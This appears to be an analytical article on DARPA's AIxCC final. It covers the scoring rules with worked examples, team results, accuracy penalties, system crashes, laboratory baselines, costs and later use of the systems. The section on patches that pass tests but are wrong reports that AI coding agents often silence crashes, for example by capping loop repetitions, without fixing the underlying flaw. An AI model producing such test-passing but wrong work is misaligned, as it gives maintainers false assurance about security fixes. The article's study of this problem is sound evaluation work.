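Patches written without a PoV were riskier still, since the system had no crash to test them on. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the systems from Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted such patches. The other three systems that could write them delayed submission. Theori's waited at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success rate into account, Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. In a six-hour challenge, Lacrosse's delay reduced the value of a correct patch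 from 6 points to 3.25.

### Three worked examples

**Example A: a flaw found, patched and bundled.** A system submits a valid PoV after a quarter of the time. The time multiplier is 0.875, so the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. Halfway through, the system submits a correct patch, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It then bundles the two, which adds half their combined value, or 3.125 points. All three submissions are accurate, so the accuracy multiplier is 1 and the challenge score is 9.375.

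In **Example B**, the system submits the same PoV, bundled with a patch that builds and passes the functional tests but does not fix the vulnerability. The patch earns no points, and the incorrect bundle subtracts half the PoV's value, leaving 1.75 − 0.875 = 0.875 points. Only one of the three submissions is accurate, so the multiplier is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.80, and the score falls to about 0.70.

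The PoV alone would have scored 1.75. Adding the useless patch without the bundle would have lowered the score only to 1.64, so the bundle caused most of the loss.

In **Example C**, the system from Example A then suspects a second flaw in the same project and submits a patch for it just before the deadline. If the patch is right, it adds 3 points. If it is wrong, only three of the four submissions are accurate, so the multiplier drops to 0.996 and the system loses about 0.04 points. The guess is worthwhile if the patch has more than about a 1.2% chance of being right. Under version 1's curve, the chance would have had to exceed 16%.

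DARPA wanted the accuracy multiplier to cancel out any gain from inaccurate submissions, but it did not deter a first guess by a system with a good record on a challenge. Zhang and colleagues explain the lenient curve as a compromise that let teams try new techniques while still penalising very inaccurate systems.

However, the penalty for a wrong patch rose with each error. If the first guess in Example C was wrong, a second needed about a 6% chance of success to be worth submitting, and a third about 10%. With ten wrong patches, the system would have lost 3.3 points, more than the 3 points it could earn with a correct patch at the deadline.

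## What the final's results show about the scoring

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, 79% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Lacrosse came last with 9.6. The category scores below are from Carney's slides and don't include the accuracy multiplier. The penalty is calculated as the sum of the category scores minus the final score.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Sum | Penalty | Final score |
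|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
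| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Before penalties, the overall ranking matched the ranking for patches alone, so DARPA's preference for patching vulnerabilities over finding them shaped the result. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoV score but finished sixth because it earned so few points for patches. According to the team's own analysis, it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

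Bundles brought in about a quarter of all points, but in practice they mostly rewarded teams a second time for good patches. Every system wrote most of its patches in response to a PoV, so it already had the correct pairing for those patches. Zhang and colleagues found that 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because the patch was bad, and only one paired the wrong items.

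### How accuracy decided second place

Without the accuracy multiplier, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 7 points. The multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points, so it finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Before the data came out, Trail of Bits (2025) named accuracy as a likely reason for its second place.

The two systems did similar amounts of useful work. Theori's produced 34 accurate PoVs and 20 accurate patches, and Trail of Bits' produced 28 and 19. But Theori's submitted 63 patches in all, while Trail of Bits' submitted only 24. A maintainer would probably prefer Trail of Bits' system, since somebody has to review every patch, so the penalty seems to have worked as DARPA intended.

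According to Trail of Bits, Theori had planned to submit up to two speculative patches for each patch based on a PoV. At that ratio, if all the speculative patches had failed and the others had all worked, a third of Theori's patches would have been correct, which is close to the actual 32%. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they suspect that the system generated patches in parallel without filtering out enough duplicates.

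Fuzzing Brain lost a larger share of its points than Theori (8.1% against 7.2%), even though a higher percentage of its submissions were correct (54% against 44%). DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so errors removed more points on challenges where a system had many points to lose.

### Why some systems stopped scoring

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth of the round's seven phases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that system stability explains most of the gap between the teams.

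They think a Wireshark challenge in the third phase probably triggered both failures. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and each took up about 20.9 GB once built, so the full set needed about 1 TB. A system that managed its storage badly could fill its disks and crash. Theori's system may also have failed to clean up after finished challenges, since its logs show language-model activity on first-phase challenges during the third phase.

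Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. After the crash, the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Seven of the planted flaws were in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, and even the winning system failed silently on every challenge based on it.

A third of the planted flaws were in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, which all appeared in the third phase or later. The organisers had made most of these flaws easy to trigger, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. A system that broke down in the third phase therefore missed some of the easiest PoV points in the round.

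This diagnosis is partly guesswork, because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers. The study's 21 authors also had a stake in the competition. About half belonged to Team Atlanta, five competed for Fuzzing Brain or Lacrosse, and six worked for the organiser Kudu Dynamics. ARPA-H funded the research, along with a gift from Team Atlanta. An explanation based on reliability favours the team whose system kept running, but the study also reports that team's failures. The USENIX Security conference published the study in August 2026 and, according to Georgia Tech (2026), named it a runner-up for the distinguished paper award.

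### What standard tools could solve in the laboratory

To judge how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran one fuzzing setup and two patching tools on the 63 planted flaws, without the pressures of the competition.

| Tool | What it was given | Resources | Flaws solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing with a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system | The harnesses that could reach a planted flaw | 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, in three runs (8,906 CPU-hours in total) | 34 found |
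| MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system | A working PoV, the sanitizer report and the crash trace | Up to three patches per run, in three runs ($222 in model fees) | 31 patched |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent | The same | The same limits ($120 in model fees) | 33 patched |

Both patching tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that was also available to the teams. A flaw counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded, and two experts checked the patches. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs often require highly structured input, such as XML.

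The study concludes that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is plausible under the scoring formula, which gives 9 points for a flaw that a system proves, patches and bundles halfway through a challenge. At that rate, 24 flaws would have beaten Theori's total. The fuzzer found 34 flaws and the two patching tools together fixed 36, though these were not all the same flaws.

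But the laboratory tools had a large advantage. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw, whereas the finalists faced 301 harnesses. The patching tools received PoVs that a competing system would have had to find itself.

The finalists also solved problems that the standard tools could not. Together they found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in delta-scans, where a language model could read the change and work out an input to trigger the crash. They also patched 16 flaws that neither patching tool had fixed.

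However, the laboratory tools fixed nine flaws that no finalist patched. One was in Wireshark, and the MultiRetrieval agent fixed it in the laboratory. Team Atlanta's system included the same agent but allowed only 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that time.

### Engineering and technical ability

These results support the objection that the scores measured engineering more than technical ability. A system could score low because it was bad at finding flaws or because it ran out of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues could not always tell which.

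This was reasonable to measure, given DARPA's practical aims. Software that needs an engineer standing by is not autonomous, and real projects have huge builds and unusual settings, on which many of the systems failed.

However, the final tested reliability under unusual conditions. Each system had one attempt, in which it had to run for almost six days without repairs and handle up to eight challenges at once on a large group of cloud machines. A maintainer is more likely to scan one project on one machine, and can restart the program if it crashes. So although the ranking is good evidence of which systems could cope with the final, it only weakly indicates which techniques are best at finding and fixing flaws. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future organisers enter their own baseline systems and collect enough detail in logs to work out why systems fail.

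### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check in the laboratory, the experts judged 20 (38%) semantically wrong because they stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw, broke something else or changed what the program did. They judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches (46%) semantically wrong too.

One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The agents often handled infinite loops in PDFBox, a PDF library, by capping the number of repetitions instead of correcting the underlying fault. A patch for systemd created a memory leak by removing a call that released memory.

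The more accurate finalists did better than the laboratory tools. Zhang and colleagues put the share of semantically wrong patches at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate. The comparison is rough, because the finalists could hold back doubtful patches and their figures come from the competition's own accuracy counts.

DARPA required patches to withstand rivals' PoVs, which could expose incomplete repairs, such as a length limit set too high. The libavif error gave a picture the wrong colours without causing a crash, so a PoV could not reveal it. Finding such an error takes a test of the intended behaviour or a human reviewer. DARPA included human review, which was practical at this scale. Checking the output of each laboratory tool took one person-week, and the seven finalists had only about 200 counted patches between them.

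Later research also questions whether passing automated tests is enough to show that a patch is good. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that silences a crash but breaks a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. It also warns that training models on patches that merely pass the tests will teach them to write more such patches. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in an existing benchmark that checks each patch against a single crashing input. The paper questions whether this proves robust repair, since the agent may have memorised published fixes or merely suppressed the crash. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) proposes combining automatic checks with structured assessment by experts.

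### How newer models do on the same flaws

The finalists used models available by mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the laboratory patching test with ten combinations of coding agents and newer models, in versions current in February 2026. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. The real improvement may be larger, because each new combination had one run, while the earlier result combined three runs.

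Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were semantically wrong, depending on the combination. The team found 145 such patches by reading all 630 by hand. The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Having a model choose among patches from several agents helped, and three candidates were usually enough.

Harder flaws lowered the success rate further. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, real vulnerabilities. When the models received information of mixed accuracy, only 26% of their patches fixed the flaw without side effects, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

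The scale of automated work has grown much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single $1.2 million run that validated 948 Linux vulnerabilities and generated patches for them.

### Why the published counts differ

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first reported 77% found and 61% patched because it used a mistaken total of 70. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA's announcement in one place describes it as a share of the flaws the systems had identified. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

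Counts of zero-days range from 18 to 27:

- DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, while disclosure to the projects was still under way.
- Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched.
- Woeste reports 27 issues that engineers reproduced after the competition.

The sources do not explain why these numbers differ. The first was provisional, and the last includes bugs that were not security problems. The Apache POI project, for instance, tells users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so it does not treat an exception as a vulnerability. Developers had already fixed some of the other bugs. The study's 25 is the best figure for what the systems found, but some of the 25 may not have been security vulnerabilities.

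The discrepancy also shows a limit of the PoV rule. A reproducible crash proves that a bug exists, but the project's maintainers decide whether it matters for security. Woeste suggests that future systems check each finding against the project's documentation before reporting it.

### What the results cost

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task (a PoV, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle) at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, in which companies can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a reported flaw.

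The figure of $152 per success is hard to reconcile with the other results. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that rate. Going by the study's submission counts, which leave out duplicates, only about 430 submissions were correct, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one flaw.

Accurate patches are closer to what a maintainer would pay for. The last column below is calculated from the study's spending and accuracy figures.

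| Team | Cloud | Language models | Accurate patches | Total cost per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 3 | $13,300 |
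| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | 1 | $7,800 |

These amounts cover everything the systems did, including finding the flaws, but not the two years of development. Spending did not affect the score as long as a team stayed within its budget, so Theori earned no extra points for having the lowest cost per patch.

### How people have used the systems since

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that most of the released systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They developed OSS-CRS, a framework that runs on a local machine and can combine parts of different systems. They adapted components from all seven finalists and, using Team Atlanta's system, found seven previously unknown bugs in six projects.

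OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2026 as a project of its AI/ML Security Working Group. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta used the framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. OpenSSF plans to help people check reports and patches before sending them to maintainers, and Diecks cites the 20–40% error rate as a reason to keep humans involved.

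Other finalists have also continued to find vulnerabilities. The fourth-placed team's FuzzingBrain page lists 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 36 by February 2026. Woeste reports that 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects in the follow-on prize scheme. These totals may overlap.

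The later finds show that the teams' work has been useful but cannot validate the final's ranking, because the teams kept changing their systems. The systems had to handle a wider range of inputs and produce reports that people could read, and Trail of Bits built a new system to analyse software inside medical devices.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori, which now sells its system under the name Xint, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. DARPA selected Xint in September 2026 to look for flaws in messaging software used in military communications, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).
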